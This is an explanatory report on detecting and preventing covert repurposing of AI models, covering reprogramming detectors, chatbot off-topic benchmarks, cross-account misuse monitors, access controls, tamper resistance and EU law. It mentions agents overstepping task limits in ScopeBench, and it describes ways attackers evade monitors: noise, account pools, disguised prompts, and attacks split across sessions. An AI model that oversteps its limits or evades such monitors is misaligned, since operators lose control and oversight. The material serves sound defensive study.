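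The experiments and the observed cases also differ in what the user hides. Elsayed and colleagues hid the task inside the picture and had no reason to disguise who was sending it. The people behind the 2026 campaigns mostly wrote readable requests and concentrated on hiding who they were, using false identities, borrowed internet connections and large numbers of accounts. A request for Python code sent to a burrito restaurant's chatbot is plainly off-topic, and a filter for such requests might catch it. Six ordinary questions a day from each of 5,380 accounts will get past that filter, and Anthropic could recognise them as one customer's traffic only by linking the accounts.

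## Tests of methods for detecting repurposing

*Stateful detection of adversarial reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that an operator can detect reprogramming. Anyone who learns a program through queries has to send the same pictures repeatedly with slightly different borders, and the paper presents a detector that looks for this repetition. Language models need other monitors because most people who repurpose a chatbot simply write to it.

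### How the stateful detector works

The detector adapts a method that other researchers devised against adversarial examples. It handles each query in three steps.

1. A small neural network, the similarity encoder, reduces the image to 256 numbers. Zheng and colleagues trained it on pairs of ImageNet photographs, so that pictures of the same kind of object get similar numbers.
2. The detector measures how far these numbers are from those of every earlier query on the account, and averages the 50 shortest distances.
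3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the query and the operator blocks the account. Otherwise, the detector stores the numbers and waits for the next query.

In symbols, it flags x if

(1/50) Σ ‖G(x) − G(xᵢ)‖ < ρ,

where G is the encoder, ρ is the threshold, and the sum covers the 50 nearest stored queries. Suppose a simpler detector used three neighbours and a threshold of 0.5. A query at distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.1 from the stored ones would average 0.3 over its three nearest, and the detector would flag it. A holiday photograph at distances of 1.6, 1.9, 2.2 and 2.5 would average 1.9 and pass.

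The researchers set the real threshold at the value where the detector would flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs sent in random order. The encoder could tell whether two photographs showed the same kind of object only 63 or 64 per cent of the time. But it doesn't need to be good at this, because two queries in a search can differ by amounts too small to see.

A blocked attacker has to open a new account, which starts with an empty history. The detector can therefore make at most one detection in every 51 queries, and the researchers report

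share of possible detections = 51 × detections / queries.

### Direct attacks and prepared attacks

Zheng and colleagues reprogrammed two ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to grade eye disease and identify skin lesions. The detector made 83 to 97 per cent of the possible detections when they searched for the program using only queries. It made 68 to 89 per cent when they first learned the program on one classifier, with full access, and then used only queries to adjust it to the other.

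The percentages hide how much an attacker gains from preparation. These are the figures for AlexNet and skin lesions.

| | Direct attack | Program prepared on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to AlexNet | 51,480 | 4,680 |
| Detections | 980 | 78 |
| Share of possible detections | 97.1% | 85.0% |
| Queries per lost account | 53 | 60 |
| Accuracy of the program | 79.7% | 78.7% |

The detection rate fell by only 12 percentage points, but the attacker lost less than a twelfth as many accounts and gave up just one point of accuracy. Losing 78 accounts might well deter a hobbyist, but it would do little to deter the companies that Anthropic accused in 2026 of running thousands of accounts at a time.

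The query counts don't seem to match the search the paper describes, though. Each count equals the number of test pictures times the number of queries per picture (780 × 66 for the direct attack). But the paper describes ten passes through 7,800 training pictures, which would take about 5.1 million queries at 66 per picture. If an attacker needs that many, both figures for lost accounts are about a hundred times too low. The number of queries an account can make before it is lost is a more dependable measure, since it doesn't depend on the length of the search.

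The paper also doesn't report the program's score on AlexNet before adjustment, which is the number that matters most in a prepared attack. The program scored 80.9 per cent on ResNet-50, where the researchers trained it, and 78.7 per cent on AlexNet after adjustment. If it already worked well on AlexNet before adjustment, the attacker could skip the search on the service. This is more likely here than for a service with secret training data, because both classifiers were trained on the same photographs.

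### Evasion and limited memory

The first version of *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges two main limits. The study did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it and tried to evade it, and it assumed unlimited memory for past queries. The published version partly addresses the first limit.

The new attacker adds random noise to each image so that the queries look less alike. With the faintest noise, the program's accuracy fell from 78–79 per cent to 18–23 per cent, and the detector still made 47 to 80 per cent of the possible detections. The heaviest noise hid most or all of the queries from the detector but left the program hardly better than an untrained one.

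The attacker in this test was weak. Even the faintest noise changed a typical pixel more than a hundred times as much as the small changes used to estimate the gradient, so it hid the signal the attacker was trying to measure. The test shows that one crude form of evasion also makes the attack fail, but it doesn't show how well the detector would work against a careful one.

The assumption of unlimited memory is less of a problem than it may seem, because queries take up little space. At four bytes per number, each query takes up about one kilobyte, so at ten million queries a day, each day's queries would need about 10 gigabytes. An attacker could try to push old queries out of a limited memory by sending unrelated ones, but would have to pay for them. Zheng and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $1,000 for the attack with the fewest detections and a memory of 10,000 queries.

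### Searching for a program and using one

All these experiments measure detection during the search. Once the attacker has a finished program, each new picture needs only one query, and the study doesn't test whether the detector would flag those queries.

Whether the detector would detect a finished program may depend largely on how alike the user's pictures are. In the prepared attack, the query count implies that each picture was sent only six times, so at least 45 of a query's 50 nearest neighbours must have been different pictures in the same border. The detector still flagged these queries. In the test with the faintest noise, when the researchers sent each picture only three times, the detector made 63 to 68 per cent of the possible detections for skin lesions and none for retinas.

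If so, the detector could mistake some honest customers for attackers, such as a clinic that sends hundreds of skin photographs for a permitted purpose. The 0.1 per cent false-positive rate doesn't cover that clinic, because it was measured on a random mixture of pictures of a thousand kinds of object. The paper does not report a test of the detector on the medical pictures without a border, which would have settled the question.

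### What a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent means

If the 0.1 per cent false-positive rate holds for a service that receives ten million queries a day, the detector will flag about 10,000 honest queries every day. If one attacker runs the direct search for skin lesions on one of those days, the detector will also flag 980 of the attacker's queries, so about one flag in eleven will be correct. If the attacker uses the prepared attack instead, the detector will flag only 78 of the attacker's queries, and fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct.

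An operator who blocked accounts at the first flag would therefore mostly punish honest customers, especially heavy users. If false flags occur at random, a customer who sends 1,000 queries has a 63 per cent chance of at least one. Waiting for several flags would help, because an attacker who triggers one every 60 queries reaches five after 300, while an honest customer would need about 5,000 queries on average. But false flags probably cluster on accounts like the clinic's, where every picture resembles the last, so a person would have to look at the images from those accounts before deciding whether to block them.

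### Changing the model at random

Zheng and colleagues know of only one earlier defence against reprogramming, a 2019 method called hierarchical random switching. It randomly varies the model while the service runs, so an attacker has no fixed structure or weights to exploit.

In principle, switching between versions of the model should hinder a query-based search, which estimates the gradient from small differences between scores. If a small change to the input shifts the loss by 0.001, but switching versions shifts it by 0.05, the attacker would have to average roughly 2,500 comparisons to reduce the random variation to the size of the signal. A stateful detector would then have more queries to examine.

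That combination remains untested. According to Zheng and colleagues, the original tests of random switching covered only attackers with full access. Random switching would be less effective against a program that works on every version of the model, and the prepared attacks suggest that programs can carry over between quite different classifiers with some adjustment. It also means that an honest customer may get different answers for the same picture. Even if it works, it only makes a program harder to find or use, and doesn't alert the operator to attempts.

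### Keeping an assistant on its task

An operator's cheapest way to monitor a chatbot with a narrow job is to instruct the model itself to refuse everything else. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on 20 open and 6 closed models, using instructions for 21 assistants, including one for bank customers and one for medical appointments. The off-topic requests were 3,351 exam questions from unrelated fields. A language model also rewrote each question to look as if it belonged to the assistant's job.

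| Model (English questions) | Answers on-topic questions | Refuses plain off-topic questions | Refuses disguised ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

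Two of the best models of 2025 rarely answered questions outside their task, but the open models that a business might host cheaply mostly answered such questions when they were disguised. Mistral was the exception, but it also turned away more than a quarter of legitimate customers. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused disguised questions ten times as often as plain ones, perhaps because the disguise itself looked like manipulation.

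Answering one disguised off-topic question can make a model more likely to answer others. Lei and colleagues gave five models, each acting as a human-resources assistant, a disguised question that the model tended to accept, then asked another question. Llama 3.3 had refused 69 per cent of disguised questions in this role, but it refused only 3 per cent after answering one. Its refusals of plain off-topic questions fell from almost 100 to 53 per cent. An operator who reviews only a sample of messages could miss the first disguised question and see only later answers, which could make the model appear to have no restrictions.

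High scores do not guarantee protection either. With a further disguise, Lei and colleagues got assistants running on ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer an off-topic programming question. People wanted similar help from Chipotle's and Amazon's bots in 2026.

All these models are more than a year old. A newer test, *ScopeBench* (2026), gave agents 30 tasks with limits on what they could touch. Automatic checks found violations in 4.4 to 32.2 per cent of runs, depending on the model. When a language model also read the complete record of each run, the estimate rose to 13.3 to 65.6 per cent. The test covers agents that overstep while pursuing a permitted goal, rather than customers with off-topic requests, so its results don't update the table. They do suggest that instructions alone still don't reliably keep models within limits, and that simple checks miss many violations.

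### Reminders and filters

Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder after each customer's message, telling the model to return to its original instructions. With the reminder, Llama 3.3 refused 85 per cent of disguised questions, up from 4, and still answered 98 per cent of on-topic ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 94 per cent, up from 37, but its answers to on-topic questions fell from 97 to 57 per cent. An operator has to test the reminder on the exact model and in every language its customers use. In Hindi, the reminder cut Mistral's on-topic answers from 67 to 19 per cent.

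Activation steering can strengthen a model's restraints as well as weaken them. Lei and colleagues steered Qwen-3 4B towards its instructions in small tests on two assistants. One of these, a bank assistant, refused 45 per cent of disguised questions with steering, up from 24 per cent without it. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies the same idea to models that handle images.

A separate filter can instead check each request before the model answers. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) defines an off-topic request as one irrelevant to the domain or scope in the assistant's instructions. It uses a language model to invent many sets of instructions, each with on-topic and off-topic requests, and trains the filter on each request paired with its instructions. An operator can therefore prepare the filter before the service has any customers, though invented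 requests may be easier to classify than real ones.

Filters make mistakes on requests at the edge of a topic. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, gives the example of someone who asks about "controlled substances" while enquiring about health benefits. It estimates that its stacked defences would wrongly refuse 7.8 per cent of legitimate requests, which it calls unacceptable for a public service. The figure is not a measurement, but four independent filters that each wrongly refuse 2 per cent of legitimate requests would together refuse about the same share.

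### Monitoring whole conversations and accounts

Off-topic filters help little when each request looks proper by itself, as in the campaigns to collect Claude's answers. Most research on this problem concerns people who split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that such attacks evaded detectors that judge one prompt at a time, and that stateful defences showed promise.

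A monitor can miss an attack spread across several sessions even when it reads all of them. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a monitor that judged each session separately, one that read the full log of every session at once, and one that kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments. When the evidence emerged only when sessions were combined, the first two lost about half their recall (the share of attacks they detected), even though the full log fitted easily within the model's capacity. The third lost the least. The comparison used 54 scenarios in each of two sets and one family of models, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

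The monitor in *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) keeps even less information. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks each component 1 if they contain it and 0 if they don't. The monitor then combines the marks for the whole account, so sessions marked 100, 000 and 010 give 110, or two of three components. Repeated or harmless sessions don't change the combined marks. The monitor flags an account once its combined marks cover a large enough share of any attack's components.

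Isak and Dressman tested this on 336 cases. Their percentages correspond to 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases.

| Monitor | Attacks detected | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 (44.6%) | 3 |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 121 (72.0%) | 7 |
| Components collected by the account | 126 (75.0%) | 6 |

Looking beyond single sessions clearly helped, but the choice between the two methods that did this mattered much less. Six false flags in 168 is a rate of 3.6 per cent. At that rate, a service with a million honest accounts would wrongly flag about 36,000 of them. The method also assumes that the attacker uses one account and uses an attack that experts have already listed.

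### Comparing accounts with one another

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for attacks spread across multiple accounts. It gives each new conversation a suspicion score and groups it with similar conversations from any customer. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together. Most requests never reach this step, so the monitor added almost no delay to about 99 per cent of traffic.

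In one test, researchers hid cyberattacks, split among many accounts, in a stream of harmless conversations. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, their monitor caught 81 to 87 per cent of the attacks and wrongly refused 2.4 to 3.1 per cent of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75 per cent at a similar rate of false refusals. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, their monitor caught 66 per cent and the standard monitor 55 per cent, at a false-refusal rate of about 1.5 per cent. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse about 15,000 of them. Harmful conversations could easily make up less than one in a hundred on such a service.

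Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then attacked successive versions of it for two months. They found weaknesses, which the researchers repaired. The monitor also caught ordinary attempts to bypass safety rules, because attackers reuse variants of the same text across accounts. This is encouraging for detecting repurposing, since the campaigns to collect Claude's answers also reused prompts.

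However, similar text cannot prove that one person is behind several accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that requests alone don't reveal who will combine the answers. These defences therefore depend on linking accounts, but stronger identity checks reduce customers' access and privacy. The account-rotation features that Hou and colleagues found in freeloading software suggest that users already commonly conceal those links.

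These monitors would also miss most repurposing, such as someone making a shopping assistant write code, because they are designed to detect users collecting the components of a weapon or a fraud. An operator could keep a similar record of tasks, such as the share of an account's requests that concern programming, but none of these studies tested that.

### Monitoring the whole application

A chatbot is usually one part of a larger application that also searches documents and runs tools. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping records at eight stages, from the customer's first message to the final reply. It lists 14 categories of threat, including theft of a model through its answers and misuse of the application.

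Several of the proposed records could help detect repurposing. One measures how far a request lies from the service's usual ones, which would probably single out Python questions sent to a restaurant's chatbot. Another checks whether an image matches the text that software extracts from it. This position paper doesn't rank the signals by how well they work. An unusual request may also come from a customer with an unusual problem, so the false-positive arithmetic applies here too.

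### What each monitor can notice

Only the similarity detector has faced adversarial reprogramming in these tests. The other rows rest partly on inference from how each monitor works.

| Monitor | Repurposing it could notice | Repurposing it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on single requests | Plain off-topic requests, conspicuous borders | Disguised requests, a second answer in the scores for an ordinary picture |
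| Filter on single outputs | Text that the provider bans | Permitted labels with a private meaning, hidden answers in a usable translation |
| Similarity within an account | The search for a program, and perhaps its later use | A finished program on varied pictures, searches spread thinly over many accounts |
| Record of an account's results | A split task that experts have listed | Unlisted tasks, work divided among accounts |
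| Comparison across accounts | Repeated prompts and variants from many accounts | Requests that many honest customers also send |
| Activations before and after an added component | Steering by that component | Anything that works through the input alone |

Repurposing is hardest to detect when someone reads a second answer from the scores the model gives ordinary pictures. An operator can counter this better by returning fewer scores than by monitoring more closely.

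### The privacy cost of keeping histories

Every stateful monitor keeps information about honest customers in order to find the few dishonest ones. The similarity detector stores 256 numbers for each picture rather than the picture itself, but that doesn't make the record anonymous. Ghorbel and colleagues identified people by comparing a network's internal features, and the stored numbers might allow something similar. If the customer is a clinic, the operator also accumulates data derived from patients' medical images.

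Isak and Dressman's record is much smaller, a row of ones and zeros for each account. Once an entry changes to one, it stays there unless the operator lets old entries expire. Without expiry, a security consultant who builds a test login page one year and an email tool the next looks steadily more suspicious.

Brown and colleagues' method intrudes the most on privacy, because it stores excerpts from customers' conversations and shows them to a language model alongside other people's. A customer may be reviewed because someone else wrote something similar. Application-wide logs also intrude on privacy, since they can contain documents and emails that an assistant retrieved, including those of people who never used the service.

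Keeping shorter histories reduces these risks but also helps a patient attacker. The similarity detector needs 50 earlier queries before it can flag anything. In one campaign that Anthropic reported, accounts averaged about 13 requests a day. At that pace, an account would reach 50 queries only on the fourth day, so an operator who deleted the records every night would never flag it.

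## Access controls and usage rules

Monitoring works only if someone recognises repurposing in the traffic. Access controls can prevent repurposing or make it difficult even when nobody recognises it, but honest customers lose the same access.

| Control | Route it closes or narrows | What still gets through | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels instead of scores | Second answers read from the scores, most gradient estimates | Finished programs, searches that need only labels | Customers who need to know how sure the model is |
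| Rate and spending limits | Long searches, bulk use of one account | Finished programs used slowly, work spread over many accounts | Customers with heavy or uneven workloads |
| Verified accounts | Cheap extra accounts | Stolen, borrowed or bought accounts | People without documents or with a reason to stay anonymous |
| Narrow application permissions | Writing code or essays through a support bot | Private meanings for permitted answers | Customers with unusual but proper questions |
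| No vector or activation inputs | Soft prompts and steering by customers | Written prompts, learned patterns in images | Researchers and auditors |
| Signed and audited components | Forged or altered steering software | A dishonest supplier with a valid signature | Small developers |

### What each control achieves

Returning labels instead of scores is most useful against the methods that are hardest to detect. An emotion recogniser that returns only "happy" gives the user no scores to compare with Anna's. Withholding scores also made AReS much less accurate on satellite photographs.

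A service that returns only labels still reveals information. Ye and colleagues proved a limit for label-only services, but it applies to one query per picture. A user may get round it by sending each picture several times with different programs, though this makes the traffic more conspicuous. Withholding scores also harms customers who rely on them, such as a clinic that uses them to tell when the model is unsure and refer the patient to a specialist.

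Rate limits hinder the search for a program much more than its use. At 1,000 queries a day, the 10,230 queries used to repurpose Microsoft's service in 2020 would take 11 days, and the ten-million-query search for face overlays would take about 27 years. Someone who already has a program could classify 50 pictures a day without reaching the limit, but a hospital with 5,000 scans a day would reach it. Spending limits mainly protect customers whose keys have been stolen.

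Both kinds of limit apply to each account separately, and one person can have many accounts. Hou and colleagues traced a freeloading program that keeps a pool of accounts, skips the inactive ones and sends each request through the first account with some allowance left. They also cite attackers who created thousands of accounts at the coding service Kilo Code to collect free credits, then resold the accounts or the access.

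Requiring verified accounts makes such pools more expensive, provided the service can't be used without an account. Aurora, another program in the same study, uses the free access that ChatGPT's website gives to unregistered visitors, so there is no account to verify or suspend. Verification also doesn't stop someone who uses a customer's stolen login. It excludes people who have no suitable documents or bank card, and it gives the operator a record of who asked what. There is little evidence on how much repurposing it would prevent.

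Chipotle could have prevented its bot from writing Python code by restricting its output to menu items, quantities and prepared replies. An operator can also turn off image uploads that the service doesn't need, which removes the indirect route to a model's input vectors. But restricting outputs doesn't protect against every method. Researchers have reprogrammed image classifiers more easily than any other type of model, even though these classifiers return only one label from a fixed list. The list limits how much information each answer can contain, but users can still assign their own meanings to the labels.

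Most commercial services already refuse vector and activation inputs, and ordinary customers lose very little because written prompts usually work better than simple steering. Signing and auditing components would be a bigger change, since none of the eight steering libraries in the 2026 audit used signatures. An operator could combine signatures with tighter privileges, so that a component could change only one layer and could not open files. Auditing components would burden a student who publishes a useful steering vector, and operators might buy only from large suppliers as a result.

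### Training a model to resist other uses

These controls don't restrict someone who has the weights, because that person can run the model on their own computer, without an account or quota, and can read every score and supply any vector. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore argues that developers who release weights must look beyond access controls and build safeguards into the model itself.

For classifiers, the main attempt to do this is non-transferable learning, which trains a model to work on an authorised kind of data and fail on others. The basic version minimises

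(loss on authorised data) − λ × (loss on unauthorised data),

where λ sets how much the developer cares about the second part. Because of the minus sign, training improves the model on authorised data and damages it on the rest. The second loss can grow without limit, which sometimes prevents training from settling, so later methods teach specific wrong answers instead, such as the next label in the list. A developer who doesn't know which data to exclude can distort the authorised pictures and treat the distorted versions as unauthorised.

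In another version, the model works only on pictures that carry a secret mark. This relies on the same weakness as adversarial reprogramming, that an added pattern can change what a model does, but here the owner uses it to restrict access.

Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, tested five methods on two collections of photographs, CIFAR and STL, that share the same labels. Each network was meant to recognise objects in one collection and fail on the other, unauthorised one. The researchers then attacked the networks using the weights and a tenth as much data as the original training set. The last three columns give accuracy on the unauthorised collection after the most successful attack of each type.

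| Method | Authorised data, before attack | Unauthorised data, before attack | After retraining on authorised data | After retraining on labelled unauthorised data | After adapting to unlabelled unauthorised data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 83.9% | 9.9% | 44.3% | 37.8% | 52.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 85.1% | 10.7% | 61.0% | 15.9% | 63.8% |
| H-NTL | 87.2% | 9.9% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 42.1% |
| SOPHON | 69.5% | 24.8% | 60.1% | 72.9% | 56.7% |
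| CUPI-domain | 86.0% | 11.3% | 60.6% | 58.4% | 43.6% |

An ordinary network scored 88.2 per cent on the authorised collection and 65.7 per cent on the unauthorised one. The training worked well before any attack, but at least one attack on each method restored most of the lost accuracy. SOPHON did worst against retraining on labelled unauthorised data, the attack it was built to resist.

Simple retraining on authorised data mostly failed to remove the protection. The TransNTL attack succeeded by exploiting a side effect: protected networks also do badly on slightly distorted authorised pictures. Training the network to answer these as it answers the undistorted ones also restores its ability to handle unauthorised pictures. The protection can also ruin the network's performance on its intended task. On a harder dataset, one method cut accuracy on authorised pictures from 45.6 to 0.8 per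 cent.

In all of these tests the attacker retrains the network, so they leave out the attack that matters most for covert repurposing, in which the attacker cannot retrain it. Hong and colleagues list as an open question whether such an attacker could still get round the restriction. A learned border on a frozen, protected classifier would be a natural test. Most of the methods assume that the unauthorised data have the same labels as the authorised data, but someone who repurposes a classifier usually wants different labels.

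### Tamper resistance in larger models

Defences against unwanted fine-tuning are also weak for generative models. *Patronus* (2025) notes that most work on them has focused on simple classifiers and does not transfer easily to image generators. For language models, *TamperBench* (2026) describes a large gap between developers' claims and outside tests. Developers often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, while other teams find that the best withstand several hundred. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

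Removing dangerous knowledge from a model has similar problems to training it to refuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that researchers have undone the best unlearning methods by retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples, or by editing particular directions in the model's activations. A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt if the model learns well from what it reads. Editing activations and adding to the prompt both work without changing the model's weights, so this evidence applies directly to repurposing.

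Leaving harmful material out of the training data had looked like the best option, mainly because a model trained on filtered data seemed hard to retrain. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes this evidence. The researchers gave an unfiltered model the same apparent resistance with little effort by changing its parameterisation, the way its weights represent it. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once one accounts for this.

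*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions that OpenAI used some of these techniques in its open gpt-oss models and reported that versions retrained for harm did not reach its high capability thresholds. This result is encouraging, but it reflects how capable the retrained models were, and a weaker model would pass the same test without any safeguard.

### Researchers, auditors and people with little data

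The access that helps someone repurpose a model also helps people find out what it can do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* argues that evaluators need to fine-tune, steer and edit open models to assess their risks, because other people will do so after release. Most developers of leading open models publish no such tests. The paper's researchers knew of only one model, gpt-oss, with a reported adversarial fine-tuning test before release. An auditor limited to written prompts could have missed the abilities that soft prompts brought out in frozen models.

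Ye and colleagues note that reprogramming is valuable when data for the new task are limited. In the satellite experiments, a query-based program beat local training when there were only four labelled examples per class. A small clinic or conservation group could have that little data. If the operator returns only labels to stop covert misuse, such users lose a method that the operator may have been happy to allow.

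*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting the release of weights doesn't address the underlying weakness. Researchers removed safeguards by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI never released, as well as the open model Llama 2. Any company that sells fine-tuning is exposed to the same attack. The argument holds for fine-tuning but not for soft prompts or steering, which a hosted service can refuse to allow.

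A reasonable compromise is to give deeper access to people who identify themselves and explain their purpose. An auditor could then steer a hosted model without being able to copy it. If companies alone decided who qualifies, they would be choosing their own critics, so someone outside the company should have a say.

### What service terms prohibit

Operators can forbid uses that they can't block. Hou and colleagues obtained and read the terms for 62 of the 64 services that freeloading projects draw on. Of these, 58 explicitly prohibit at least one of five practices. The counts below also include conditional restrictions, such as a ban on resale but not on free sharing.

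| Practice | Services that restrict it |
|---|---|
| Automated access | 57 (91.9%) |
| Redistribution to other users or applications | 50 (80.6%) |
| Getting round usage limits | 49 (79.0%) |
| Account sharing | 48 (77.4%) |
| Extra accounts or repeated free offers | 35 (56.5%) |

The terms of 12 services don't mention redistribution, but 11 of them prohibit something else that a reseller would probably need to do. The rules can also differ between editions of one product. The international terms for Tencent's coding tool CodeBuddy ban redistribution outright, while the terms for its Chinese personal edition ban it only under certain conditions.

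All five practices concern how a person obtains or passes on access, not the task they use it for. A customer who pays for one account, types every request by hand and uses a shopping assistant to write code would break none of these rules, although the operator might have another clause about intended use. The 58 services are therefore good evidence that providers forbid freeloading, but much weaker evidence of whether they forbid repurposing.

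Terms also need a penalty, usually suspending or closing the account. This does little to deter someone with twenty accounts, and it can't be applied to someone who never registered. Hou and colleagues reported all 513 projects to GitHub, which had already put warnings on two of them.

### Legal views of the Chipotle case

Chipotle's terms forbid users to alter the company's services except as reasonably necessary to use them for their intended purpose. Gizmodo asked lawyers whether the developers who connected the ordering bot to a coding tool had broken that clause or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

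Joseph DeMarco, a cybercrime lawyer, thought a hacking case very unlikely because the bot is free and open to the public and nobody guessed a password. Yafit Lev-Aritz, who teaches law at Baruch College, saw a stronger case for breach of the terms, because rerouting the bot into a coding tool has nothing to do with customer support. But a company suing for breach normally has to show what the breach cost it, which Lev-Aritz said is difficult when the service is public and the extra use hardly changes the company's costs.

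Going by Vercel's figures, the losses are either too small to justify a lawsuit or large enough to attract people who take care to hide their identity. At its estimated half a cent per request, 10,000 coding questions would cost an operator $50, far less than a lawyer's letter. At the peak rate of its April incident, the bill would have passed $10,000 a day, enough to justify suing, but the traffic came through connections that hid its origin.

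Damages are even harder to identify when the user pays. Tsai and colleagues paid Clarifai its normal price for every query they used to turn its content filter into an autism classifier, so any loss to the company would have to come from harm to its reputation or legal trouble over an unapproved medical use.

Lev-Aritz saw the greatest legal risk in the invitation to copy the project. The project's page included instructions for doing the same to the bots of other companies, such as Home Depot and Expedia. Those instructions help establish intent, which could strengthen a hacking case, and they give more companies a reason to sue. The developer, who acted openly and as a joke, may therefore face more legal risk than someone who repurposes a bot covertly.

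### Where the NIST taxonomy puts repurposing

Engineers who record an incident may use NIST's 2025 taxonomy instead of the law to classify it. Its misuse category requires getting around a technical restriction on a generative system, so some kinds of repurposing fit better than others. Disguising a programming question to get past a bot's instructions fits fairly well, but asking a bot that has no such instructions fits badly. Reprogramming an image classifier falls outside the category because a classifier isn't a generative system.

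Without a separate category for unintended tasks, the closest match for a reprogrammed classifier is an attack that makes outputs incorrect. Recording it that way could lead to the wrong repair, because the standard response to such attacks is adversarial training, which made practically no difference to reprogramming when Elsayed and colleagues tested it. A separate category would at least direct the engineer to the operator's statement of purpose and to what the user did with the answers.

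### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish this from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition is outside the intended purpose.

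Article 25 of the AI Act covers changes of purpose. Suppose a general writing assistant is not classed as high-risk, and an employer starts using it to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. The employer then counts as the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The rule can apply even when the model is frozen, because the amended text, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, doesn't require any change to the model.

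The original provider is no longer responsible for that system but has to help the new provider with documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing. It doesn't have to do this if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a term can therefore have legal effect even if nobody obeys it. But under the draft guidelines, if a provider excludes high-risk uses in its terms and promotes them in its advertising, its system is still high-risk.

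Most of the repurposing described so far would not trigger Article 25, because counting squares and writing Python are not high-risk uses. Covert use may also fall outside it. If the provider's documents define a system's intended purpose, a customer who secretly uses the system for something else may have misused it without modifying that purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a general-purpose system defines its purpose in the regulatory sense, which would make the user responsible. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) described as still in progress in June.

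The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for systems built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), national authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but in practice an authority can use those powers only once its government has set it up. The employer in the example would therefore become the provider of a high-risk system but have no high-risk duties until December 2027.

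Article 25 also requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and access they will provide. It exempts most tools and components released under a free and open-source licence. Open-source steering packages like those in the audit would probably qualify for this exemption, so an operator who wants signatures and records will have to request them from the packages' developers.

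### Purpose limitation for trained models

Under the principle of purpose limitation in European data protection law, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. The rule is much weaker once someone has trained a model on the data, because the model may not count as personal data. In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose applying the principle to the trained model itself.

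Article 25 lets people change a system's purpose and gives them duties if the new use is high-risk, whereas purpose limitation would make the original purpose binding. For example, an emotion recogniser could not be used to identify people, even if its scores made that possible.

The proposal suits narrow models best. A general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose, and its developer could describe its purpose so broadly that the rule excluded nothing. Strict limits would also stop harmless and useful work, such as turning an ImageNet classifier into a malware detector. An exception for compatible uses would help, but someone would have to decide what counts as compatible, probably without seeing how the model is used. And if the weights are public, the developer has no contact with most of the people the rule is meant to bind.

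### Enforcing a rule against a use nobody can see

A rule deters a calculating user only if

(chance of being caught) × (penalty) > (gain from breaking the rule).

If a user gains $10,000 by breaking the rules and the fine is $500,000, the fine deters them only if the chance of being fined exceeds 2 per cent. A larger fine can compensate for a small chance but not for a chance of zero. The chance is roughly zero when the pictures are ordinary, the labels are correct and the user works out the second answer outside the operator's system. When monitoring does raise a flag, it is wrong so often that the flag might justify a question to the customer but hardly a fine.

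The hardest case is an organisation that runs an approved model on its own cameras. Ghorbel and colleagues describe an owner who changes neither the model nor the input and cites the supplier's trustworthiness as proof of compliance. An inspector who compared the weights with the supplier's and watched the camera feed would find nothing wrong.

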